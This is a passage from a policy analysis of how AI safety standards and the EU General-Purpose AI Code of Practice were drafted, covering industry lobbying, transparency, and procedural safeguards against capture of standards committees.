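In November 2025, while the committee was still trying to catch up with the law, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), these rules would apply only once standards and other support were available. Even without that support, they would apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to the amended rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

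There is a good argument for delaying the Act's obligations until the standards are ready. Without standards, every provider has to work out alone what the Act means by, say, adequate human oversight, and small firms can least afford the lawyers. But the delay also changes what companies want from the standards committee. Under the original timetable, a provider had reason to want standards early, because it would have to obey the Act with or without them. If late standards also postpone the obligations, a provider that dislikes the obligations gains by delaying the standards. Final dates limit this problem, because the obligations then apply even if the standards are still unfinished.

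The Commission had another way to put pressure on the committee, because the Act allows it to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. The neutral party in Farrell and Simcoe's paper plays a similar role when it steps in after a deadline. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were poor. That probably reassured the experts in JTC 21, but it also removed a reason for them to hurry.

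In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the one that has governed European standardisation since 2012. One of its aims is to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes openness in computing. JTC 21 has already done better than the proposed average with EN 18286, which took about three years and five months from the Commission's first request to legal effect, despite the dispute over 42001. Even so, the standard was widely criticised as late.

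AI also changes a lot in four years. SC 42 published its standard on AI concepts and terminology in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year. By December 2025, an amendment to cover generative AI had been approved with comments still attached, and SC 42 was already planning another to add vocabulary for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A standard like EN 18286 should go out of date more slowly than a list of definitions, because a provider needs clear responsibilities and good records whatever kind of system it sells. A delay would affect the drafts on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity more, because the methods for testing and attacking AI systems change along with the systems.

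## Frontier AI safety rules drafted outside standards bodies

JTC 21's standards do not cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These models can do many different tasks and change faster than other AI models, and the AI Act sets separate obligations for their providers. Companies with the most advanced models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. When these obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, no harmonised standard explained how to meet them, so the Commission relied on a voluntary set of rules, the Code of Practice.

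### Why the rules came before the standards

A committee that takes three years or more to write a standard can't keep up with models that companies replace every few months. It also has little established practice to draw on. Researchers are still working out how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and few people outside the companies can check the results.

In the meantime, companies usually decide for themselves what the law requires. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* explains how this happens, mostly using high-risk systems as examples. A law may require adequate testing without defining it, so the provider writes down what it did and why that was adequate. When something goes wrong, courts and regulators turn to this document because they have nothing else to compare the system with. US employment law once solved a similar problem. It forbids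 hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, and in 1978 federal guidelines set out how to measure these disparities for paper-and-pencil tests. Nobody has done the same for AI hiring tools, so the companies running them decide how to measure disparities themselves.

A stopgap text can also become the first draft of the standard. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a possible "bridge" to harmonised standards for general-purpose models. By the time a committee starts on those standards, companies will have hired staff and written procedures to fit the Code. Anyone who wants a different rule will have to explain why those companies should redo that work. WHATWG's draft of HTML5 had a similar advantage at the W3C.

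### Thirteen drafters and about 1,000 participants

The Commission's AI Office chose 13 experts to write the Code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Office wanted independent people with no financial interest in the outcome. The experts ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance.

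The Code's roughly 1,000 participants could only comment, and the 13 experts decided what to do with their comments, whereas members of a standards committee write the text and can delay it. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) points out that no EU legislation governs how to write a code of practice, which left much to the Commission's discretion.

The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Time was short throughout. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024 with comments due by 15 January, so the comment period ran over Christmas. The drafters admitted that some passages might be unchanged only because they hadn't got to them yet.

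Work on the Code began in September 2024 and ended with the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. EN 18286 took roughly four times as long. The Code was probably faster in large part because 13 people made the final decisions, so no opponent could delay agreement until the others gave in. The process was also more open than a standards committee's in that anyone could read three successive drafts and trace how a clause changed between them.

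### Who could talk to the drafters

In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission in a private meeting that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reported the complaint on 30 April 2025. Google was right by headcount, since model providers made up about one in twelve of the nearly 400 organisations the AI Office had approved. Fifteen American companies accounted for almost half of the model providers on the reported invitation list, which implies a little over 30 providers in total.

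The providers also had their own workshops with the drafters. The other 350 or so organisations took part in working-group meetings and crowded plenaries, where they couldn't unmute or write in a chat. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that controversial questions sometimes went unanswered, and that participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops despite a commitment to share them. There was also no full list of participants, so Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

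Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. By then, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19.

The Commission denied favouring anyone, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that everyone had an equal chance to take part using "the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's documents. The second draft lists provider workshops as a key feature of the process. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes dedicated workshops for providers and member states, but only a plan to hold workshops for civil society and companies that build on the models.

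The AI Office also paid three outside organisations to support the work, and all of them had ties to model providers. Wavestone, a consultancy, had won a Microsoft partner award. Intellera, another consultancy, belonged to Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS, a think tank, had Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

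Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and communications, but also reviewed or summarised written comments. Handling the comments carries some influence, because 13 people with a few weeks to deal with 354 submissions probably relied on summaries. But nobody has shown that a summary was slanted, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

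### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Corporate Europe Observatory saw confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member states about the second draft. Both companies used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be moved from the list of risks that companies must assess to the optional list. It was on the optional list in the third draft.

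| Version | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five risks that every signatory must treat as systemic |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional, with four compulsory risks remaining |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Still not among the four compulsory risks, but signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights |

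The provision was already fairly narrow, covering only "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination. In comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) objected to both qualifiers. It argued that "large-scale" could lower the priority of discrimination against small minorities, and that it was unclear how the law on "illegal" discrimination applied to AI models. The second draft kept both words and excluded intentional misuse.

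Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* lists the four risks that stayed compulsory in the third draft: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), civil society participants protested that the draft had reduced risks to fundamental rights, and those from child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, to voluntary measures in an appendix. A company had to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Suppose a company discovers that its new model ranks women's job applications lower than men's. The second draft would have required the company to include this in its risk assessment. Under the third, it could argue that the problem wasn't specific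 to advanced capabilities because its older, weaker model did the same.

Torchio and Goodgeri give the final text too much credit for dropping the two-level list, since the same four risks are still compulsory for every signatory. For other risks, signatories must consider several broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and judge which are systemic. This duty is firmer than the one in the third draft, but the company still makes the first judgement. Torchio and Goodgeri themselves want the next revision to add discrimination to the list.

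### What the identical wording proves

Identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers is good evidence that the companies worked from a common text, but much weaker evidence that the text changed anyone's mind, because the lobbying papers match each other rather than the Code. The papers could have looked exactly the same if the drafters had already decided in January to move discrimination.

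The shared wording also has an ordinary explanation. Several model providers jointly wrote *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a response to the second draft that they marked confidential. Companies that prepare such a paper together would naturally reuse its sentences in their own papers. This is still coordination between competitors, and a ministry that receives the same argument from two of them may think each reached it independently. But companies, charities and trade unions all share drafts with allies, and a reader could at least discover this overlap by comparing the papers.

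The timing fits the lobbying explanation. According to Microsoft's entry in the German lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), the company sent the German economy ministry two papers on 10 February 2025, a month before the third draft. The shorter paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, covers copyright, trade secrets, outside evaluators and security in two pages and doesn't mention discrimination. Microsoft may have made that request in the longer paper, but it apparently wasn't among the points the company most wanted officials to read.

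The drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a less capable model can discriminate as badly as an advanced one. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the change to this narrow reading of the law and rejects that reading, because the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of such risks.

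The second draft, published in December, already showed signs of the narrow reading. Its criteria for choosing risks included whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether model providers could meaningfully assess it. The AI Office added a note that the whole list might belong in its own guidelines instead. The criteria and the note predate the February papers, but this timing doesn't rule out company influence, because Microsoft had also written to the German ministry on 13 December, six days before the draft appeared.

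Another test of influence is what companies asked for and didn't get. In April 2025, Microsoft sent the ministry *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The table compares three of Microsoft's requests with the final text.

| Microsoft's request | Final Code |
|---|---|
| Drop the early "adequacy assessment" of each model | Dropped |
| Make assessment by outside experts optional | Still compulsory, except for models similarly safe to ones that already comply |
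| Move harmful manipulation off the compulsory list | Still compulsory |

The third request is the most informative. Microsoft argued that manipulation depends mostly on how a company builds a model into a product, so it can't be measured well in the model alone. One could say much the same about discrimination, yet the drafters kept manipulation on the list, so they weren't accepting every company request. But a company may ask for more than it expects to get, so one refusal doesn't show that its lobbying failed overall. In June, Microsoft also asked for a grace period, and after publishing the Code, the AI Office announced a lenient first year for signatories.

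The companies probably helped bring about a change that some of the drafters or the AI Office's lawyers already favoured. Saying more would require the drafters' own reasons and the minutes of the provider workshops.

There is even less evidence for the last four months. The public saw no new version between the third draft and the final one. According to Torchio and Goodgeri, experts in the working groups noticed a distinct drop in openness at about this time. The final text no longer had a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers. Microsoft hadn't asked for this in its April paper, and the published drafts don't show who did. The change is a serious loss for safety, because employees may be the only people who know about a dangerous model before its release. Under the final Code, the AI Office gets a model's full safety report only when the company puts the model on the market.

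Industry and members of the European Parliament both accused the Code's drafters of rewriting the law. In December 2024, the technology industry's lobby group CCIA complained in *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) that the second draft revived ideas lawmakers had rejected, including compulsory third-party assessment. Three months later, members of the European Parliament made the opposite complaint in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), telling the responsible commissioner that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. Each side could cite part of the Act, because lawmakers had left the hardest questions for the Code to settle.

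### The power to refuse to sign

There is a good case for giving providers extra time with the drafters. The part of the Code on systemic risks concerns only a few companies, which know things about their models that nobody else does. They may also be unwilling to discuss a security weakness in front of 1,000 people. A voluntary text that none of them accepts achieves little, as happened with Do Not Track. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", because the AI Act hadn't obliged the Commission to include civil society.

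But a company whose signature is needed also gains power over the text. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the big providers, and that the Commission therefore wanted to give them just enough to get them to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by its signatures, which made threatening not to sign useful to companies. Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, five months before the text was final.

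Nemitz and Oueslati also write that a few leading US companies met the Commission one-to-one and that only they saw the latest version of the text. They don't document this, but Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025, and the working-group experts' complaints are consistent with the claim. If the claim is accurate, the last round of consultation was more private than the first three.

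The companies' threat not to sign the Code should have given them less leverage than it appeared to. Websites that ignored Do Not Track faced no consequences, but a company that rejects the Code must still obey the AI Act, so it has to design its own way of complying and convince the AI Office that this works as well as the Code. The Commission can also give the Code general validity through a further legal act, whether or not companies sign. It could therefore have refused more of their requests without losing the rules, although a public refusal to sign by several American companies would have been politically awkward. The US government had already written to the Commission to oppose the Code.

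Most of the large Western providers eventually signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the one on copyright. This fits the account of a participant from a non-profit organisation, who told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

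The copyright chapter seems to have changed more between the second and third drafts. A duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on other people's datasets became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Companies may have used much of their bargaining power on copyright, which has little to do with safety, and that could help explain why outside evaluation stayed in the text.

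### Three other ways to write the first draft

Governments and companies have also tried routes outside standards bodies. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, could also supply technical material. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the potential benefits of standards in this field, such as clear guidelines for companies and a common baseline for evaluating models.

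In March 2025, NIST, a US government agency, announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts" of AI standards. Its staff collect suggestions, publish an outline and then a fuller text for comment, and propose the result to a standards body. Early topics included how to document datasets and models and how to test AI systems. NIST published its outline on testing that July and took comments until September.

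Once NIST has submitted a zero draft, the members of the standards body can change it as they like, but outsiders will have a dated public text to compare with the finished standard. If a demanding test is in the zero draft and missing from the standard, they will know that the committee removed it, though not who asked for the removal. A zero draft also saves less time than its name might suggest, because the committee still has to settle any disagreement that NIST leaves unresolved.

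The British government's technology department drafted a code on the cyber security of AI with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and said from the start that it wanted to turn the text into an international standard. It asked for views on the draft between May and August 2024 and published the final code in January 2025. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025, and a full European standard followed about nine months later.

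The largest visible change came from the public consultation, which led to a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models safely. ETSI kept the 13 principles and broke them down into more detailed requirements. Anyone who wanted to affect the standard's structure therefore had to do so in the summer of 2024, when the text was still a British government document. Organisations elsewhere in Europe could respond, but many would have had no reason to think a British consultation concerned them.

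This route was fast partly because developers and their customers both lose when someone steals a model or tampers with its training data, so they have less to disagree about than they do on discrimination or outside evaluation. A rule on when a company may not release a model would probably take longer.

At the Frontier Model Forum, industry alone writes the first draft. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the forum published a series of technical reports on how companies can set risk thresholds, test models for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. Readers can see the finished reports, but not the drafts, the disagreements between members or how long the members took to reach agreement.

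The Forum's reports aren't standards, and nobody has to follow them. They are likely to have influence because they are available when drafters need them. A group that needs a definition of a risk threshold by the next morning will find it hard to reject a clear one that several leading developers already accept. That definition may also be the best available, since these companies have done more of the relevant testing than almost anyone else. But governments and standards bodies that use it are relying on a Forum that can publish only what its members agree on. A test that one member finds too expensive might never appear in a report, and outsiders would have no earlier version to check for it.

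### The US testing framework

The least visible of these texts comes from the US government. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement.

The government's actions that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (*Lawfare*, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

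In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test for weapons knowledge could show people what to ask a model, and a company that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass. Neither reason justifies withholding the names of the companies the government consulted or the general kinds of risk it tests for.

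This route is impressively fast, since the government was restricting models in the same month as the order. But if a standards body later takes over the tests, its members will inherit choices they can't trace to anyone. They also won't know whether a test was left out for technical reasons or because a developer objected.

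## Safeguards against capture and what each costs in time

Standards bodies already use most of the safeguards that could limit private influence over an AI safety standard, often for much less contentious subjects. For example, an American association that writes radon standards asks its committee members for more information than JTC 21 does about who pays them.

### Naming employers and clients

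The radon association, AARST (2026), must disclose on request each committee member's name, affiliation and any sponsors. The rule expressly covers consultants and allows for members whose affiliation is not their employer. ACCT (2025), which writes standards for zip lines and ropes courses, asks applicants about any affiliations that might affect how it classifies them.

The IETF may be moving the other way. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Bradner, 1998) reminded participants of the requirements for disclosing conflicts of interest. In Salz's draft revision (2026), the same sentence refers only to intellectual property, though the change could be merely editorial.

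The argument for disclosure rests mainly on theory, such as the example of A and B, and on scandals such as the boiler letter. Filling in a disclosure form adds a few days at most, and members can do it while the committee is still recruiting.

A company can get around a simple disclosure form by paying a trade association that then hires the consultant. The form should therefore ask who ultimately pays for the person's work on the standard and which of their other clients have a stake in it.

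Disclosure could also push private talks further out of sight. An expert who must report every call with a competitor may stop taking notes, or leave the calls to a colleague who isn't on the committee. This risk is a good reason not to require a log of conversations, which nobody could check. It is a weaker objection to making experts declare their employers and clients, because contracts and invoices can expose a false declaration, and in the US a company that rigs a standard already risks an antitrust suit.

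### Working in public

Bradner's rules require every IETF working group to have a mailing list with a public archive and to take all its actions in a public forum. Minutes must list the attendees, and documents should be available two weeks before the session that discusses them. 3GPP's records are complete enough that Baron and Gupta could build a database of attendance, contributions and votes. By contrast, ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns that all ongoing projects are confidential. The newsletter, one of the main public sources on JTC 21, had about 500 subscribers when the European Commission replied to the Ombudsman.

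According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission gave personal data and copyright as its reasons for not releasing JTC 21's minutes. The copyright problem seems solvable, since experts already assign CEN and CENELEC the exploitation rights in their contributions. Publishing names is a harder problem, but a committee could make agreeing to it a condition of joining.

Public lists help critics find each other quickly, as they did in the revolt against the Kobe decision. The delay is small, perhaps two weeks when a document misses the deadline for a meeting. These rules probably don't explain why the IETF became much slower between 2001 and 2020, because they date from 1998 or earlier.

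Participants can evade the rule by agreeing on a text privately and posting it once finished. They can also hide a decision in a very long discussion. Bradner warns that one or two people may write most of the messages on a topic, and advises chairs to summarise and archive the main arguments once a discussion ends.

Openness may also favour those who can attend every meeting, usually companies selling something. In *Standards Stakeholders*, Updegrove (2006) cites a study of working groups at ISO, the IETF and a United Nations telecommunications body in which 60% of participants represented vendors or service providers. A closed committee gives the same companies an even bigger advantage, though, because people who miss its meetings can't read what happened. The IETF also forbids its groups to exclude people who take part only by email. But Ingvarson saw good proposals fail when nobody was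 there to defend them, so email helps only if the chair makes the group answer written objections.

### Bringing side agreements back to the group

The IETF lets a small "design team" have closed membership and meet in private. The team can be anything from a few people chatting in a hallway to a set of appointed experts, but the whole working group may approve, reject or change what it produces. If a face-to-face meeting decides something new, or departs from what the mailing list had agreed, the decision must go back to the list. Bradner considers two weeks enough for this.

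Giving working groups the right to reject a draft probably offers the most protection for the time it takes. People can still solve problems over dinner or by phone, as they often do, but what they agree on there is not final. The working groups did not have this right over the texts of JTC 21's emergency drafting group in 2025. Restoring it might have added two weeks per text, or considerably more if they had used it.

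In the IETF's version, Bradner tells the chair to treat a decision as confirmed if 100 people in a meeting agreed and only a few on the mailing list object. Salz's draft keeps this advice. It fits badly with Resnick's principle that five people with an unanswered technical objection can outweigh 100 supporters, and it favors a company that can send many people to a meeting. A chair may also set aside a comment as old or minor, which makes it easy to dismiss someone who learned of a side agreement late. A team could reduce both problems by publishing the alternatives it rejected and the objections it couldn't resolve, which might take a day to write.

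### Limiting each interest's share

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits US standards bodies. Under its traditional limits, no interest category may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on a committee writing any other standard (ANSI, 2021).

The idea of balancing producers against other members goes back to a dispute over steel around 1900, described in Yates and Murphy's *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting*. William Webster, who chaired an American subcommittee on steel, had added many steel makers to it. Critics said its work was too lenient and called it a "Manufacturers' Specification." Webster replied that the steel makers came to meetings and the other engineers were too busy. When five more producers asked to join, the parent association admitted them but asked for five engineers from outside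 manufacturing as well. The American Society for Testing Materials, which grew out of this association in 1902, ruled that producers could never outnumber consumers and independent experts combined.

The new society gained both sides' confidence, but a colleague gave much of the credit to its president, Charles Dudley, a railway chemist whom steel makers considered fair. Because the rule and Dudley's presidency began at the same time, it is hard to tell which mattered more. Limiting seats also doesn't help engineers who are too busy to participate.

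The easiest way around a one-third limit on each category of members is to split related interests into separate categories. A notice from ANSI about standards for nuclear reactors in space lists designers, manufacturers and consultants separately. In an extreme case, ten of each could fill a 30-seat committee without breaking the limit.

The definitions would matter just as much in JTC 21, where Corporate Europe Observatory found 78 company employees and consultants. If they formed one category and nobody left, the committee would need 91 more members from outside industry to meet the one-third limit. If consultants had their own category, it would need only 19 more. Finding 19 qualified volunteers might take a few months, and finding 91 could take years. This may be why AARST's rule is only that no category "should" exceed a third, and why Updegrove admits that full participation often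 has to remain an aspiration.

Critics also worry that balancing the membership will bring in people who don't understand the subject. That is a real risk for a test of whether a model can help someone attack a power station. But developers don't have all the relevant expertise. Someone who runs a power station knows which attacks would matter, and people without a computing background noticed gaps in the IEEE's work on bias. ACCT considers both qualifications and balance when it picks members. Caillaud and Tirole's model suggests a stricter criterion of whether new members will study the evidence themselves, which many will need money to do.

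### Paying for participation

The four EU-funded organisations in JTC 21 together receive about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million of this and ECOS €833,000. By comparison, Updegrove wrote in 2006 that a company's annual dues for the most ambitious industry consortia could reach $1 million.

The funding has grown since 2015, and the organisations now take part in more technical discussions, but their influence has grown less than their participation. According to Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025), a summary of the Commission's evaluation, they often lack the resources, expertise and time to be effective. Grant applications and reporting have also become more expensive.

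Grants to European organisations may also fail to reach the national level, where countries decide how to vote. At a hearing organised by EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum described unequal opportunities to participate, "particularly at national level". He wanted an accountable public body to develop standards that support EU policy. Small firms also remain dissatisfied, and Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (December 2026) called for stronger representation.

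Paying people to attend doesn't itself slow a committee down, but someone with time to read a draft will raise objections that nobody would otherwise have made. A company could abuse the system by funding a friendly campaign group, so civil society members should also have to declare their funders.

### Independent editors and appeals

IETF groups usually appoint different people as chair and editor, so that one person doesn't both declare the consensus and write it down. This adds no time, but it doesn't make the editor independent of industry. The Code of Practice went further and put independent experts in charge of the text. That probably helped speed up the drafting, but companies then concentrated on reaching those experts. An independent editor should therefore publish a list of outside meetings and give a reason for each major change.

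A second independent review can catch what an editor misses. In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer organisation ANEC asks for a permanent group inside the Commission, rather than outside consultants, to assess standards. The Commission's existing checklist for this work includes whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests. These criteria would be demanding for many current AI evaluations.

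Appeals help people who lost because someone ignored the procedure. IETF participants can appeal decisions by a chair, an area director (a senior manager) or the IESG. In the EU, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally after the Commission has cited a standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Such an objection doesn't delay publication, but a bad standard can stay in force while the Commission considers it.

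Appeals can also be used to stall, so a sensible compromise would be to suspend only the disputed clause. They can fail even when the hearing is fair, as Carlon's did at the NFPA. An appeal also can't settle a choice between two sound proposals. *Consensus-Blocked Decisions in the IETF* (Hardie, 2004), an experimental document, addresses that problem for groups that must decide but can't reach consensus.

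### Deadlines, provisional texts and early drafts

Bradner requires each working group to have a timetable, preferably with a milestone every three to six months. "Internet-Draft finished" is an acceptable milestone, while "discuss via email" is not. Dates also let people with little time see when their input will matter most. But deadlines have little effect if nothing happens when they are missed. The IETF slowed down despite this rule, and Salz's draft would make milestones optional.

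Moving the date is worse because it rewards lateness. Postponing parts of the AI Act carried this risk, but members of the European Parliament voted for it by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

A provisional specification gives companies something to use while the argument continues. The IETF's drafts expire after at most six months, but publishing a new version resets the expiry date. The July 2026 version of Salz's revision was due to expire on 7 January 2027, and the August version expires on 18 February (IETF, 2026). Nobody has to follow these drafts, so their expiry matters little. Expiry would matter more for a provisional safety test with legal effect, because a developer that disliked the test could escape it by blocking a replacement until the test expired.

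The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim results to support conformity. Neither change would help much without a rule for what happens when a deadline is missed.

Publishing drafts early, as NIST does with its zero drafts, takes almost no time and gives outsiders longer to find mistakes. It can also make a bad idea harder to remove, because companies start building to the draft and then resist changes, as some did with Dual_EC_DRBG. Labelling uncertain tests as trials would at least warn companies that those tests may change.

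### A government text in reserve

The AI Act has a fallback for late or inadequate standards. Article 41 lets the European Commission adopt common specifications if the standards bodies have refused its request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that don't meet the request or don't adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission can do this only if it hasn't already cited a suitable standard and doesn't expect to cite one within a reasonable period. It must consult an advisory forum, and a committee of national representatives votes on the text. Companies that follow the specifications get a presumption of conformity, while those that don't must show that their own methods are at least as good. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, it repeals the specifications.

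A fallback changes the incentive to stall because a company can no longer count on having no rule if the committee fails. Suppose a developer would pay €4 million to comply with the committee's standard, €6 million to comply with the government's text and nothing if neither existed. If it blocks agreement until the deadline, and the chance that the government acts is *p*, its expected cost is 6*p* million. At *p* = 25% that is €1.5 million, so the developer stalls. At 90% it is €5.4 million, so the developer settles. The threshold is two thirds. (This leaves out what the company saves during the delay, which would raise the threshold.)

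However, a strict fallback can give the other side a reason to stall. If a consumer group values the committee's standard at 4 and the government's text at 6, a 90% chance of getting the government's text is worth 5.4, so the group should hold out for it. But if the government's text is clumsier, costing developers more and protecting people less, the group might value it at only 3. Holding out is then worth 2.7, and both sides prefer to negotiate. Officials working without the committee's experts may write such a text unintentionally.

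By this reasoning, the Commission weakened its position when it disclaimed any plans for common specifications. The "reasonable period" condition weakens it further, because a committee can keep a standard close to completion indefinitely. Before adopting common specifications for tests of dangerous capabilities, the Commission would also have to request a standard on the obligations for general-purpose models. Article 41 covers those obligations, but the Commission's 2025 request concerned high-risk systems.

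The threat may be growing more credible. The Council of the EU (2026) has published an amendment on common specifications for six product regulations, and KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* describes how the Commission now links such specifications to competitiveness. *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade authority, Kommerskollegium, warns of unresolved copyright questions and of fragmentation if the EU expands their use before reforming the wider system. Private lobbying can also capture a government text, so the government should publish it before the committee starts work.

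### An invented standard on dangerous capabilities

Suppose a regulator wants a standard for testing whether a new AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The illustrative timetable below combines the safeguards above with CEN's 12-week enquiry and eight-week vote.

| Month | Public steps | Private talks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The regulator requests the standard, publishes its fallback text and sets a deadline at the end of month 15 | Officials may meet companies but must list the meetings |
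| 2 | Members declare employers, clients and funders. Developers and people they pay get at most ten of 30 seats. Grants begin | Members may talk freely |
| 3 | An independent editor publishes the first draft and opens a public mailing list | Anyone proposing a privately agreed text must name the organisations behind it |
| 4 | Six named members work on disputed clauses | The six may meet behind closed doors |
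| 5 | The six publish their text, rejected alternatives and open objections. The committee has two weeks to accept, change or reject it | The six must report any outside proposal they used |
| 6 | The committee publishes a provisional specification, valid until the end of month 15 | Members may talk freely |
| 7–8 | Developers and outside evaluators try the tests on real models | They may compare results privately but must report any that lead to a change |
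| 9–11 | The public enquiry runs for 12 weeks | Companies must declare comments they coordinated across countries |
| 12 | The editor answers each substantive comment, and the committee reviews the changes for two weeks | The editor must list outside meetings |
| 13–14 | Countries vote | Members may talk freely, including on the official platform |
| 15 | The standard takes effect or the fallback replaces the provisional text. Appeals begin | Nobody may lobby the appeal panel privately |

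Suppose that in month 4 a developer phones one of the six to complain that a biology test gives different results each time. The call is allowed and doesn't have to be logged. But if the six then want to delete the test, they must publish the proposal, name the developer and supply the data. An evaluator with no ties to the developer then has two weeks to repeat the test. If the results vary, the private call has helped the committee avoid a bad test, and if they don't, the committee can keep it.

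Some of the evidence will be too dangerous to publish. The exact questions about weapons could go into a restricted annex, with a public note of who wrote and checked it and what it covers. Members from outside industry would also need access to the annex, or developers would be the only ones able to judge the most important part of the standard.

The two reviews add four weeks, and recruiting a balanced committee might add another four, so these safeguards take up about two of the 15 months. That is much less than JTC 21 lost in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. The 15-month schedule is optimistic, since EN 18286 took nearly three times as long. It also depends on the regulator having the legal power to approve a provisional text and using its fallback in month 15.

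Developers will release new models during those 15 months, and some tests will become too easy or miss new abilities. The committee could put the test questions and pass marks in annexes that it updates every six months, again with a two-week review. Developers would have good reason to lobby over those pass marks, so the same disclosure rules would have to apply to each update.
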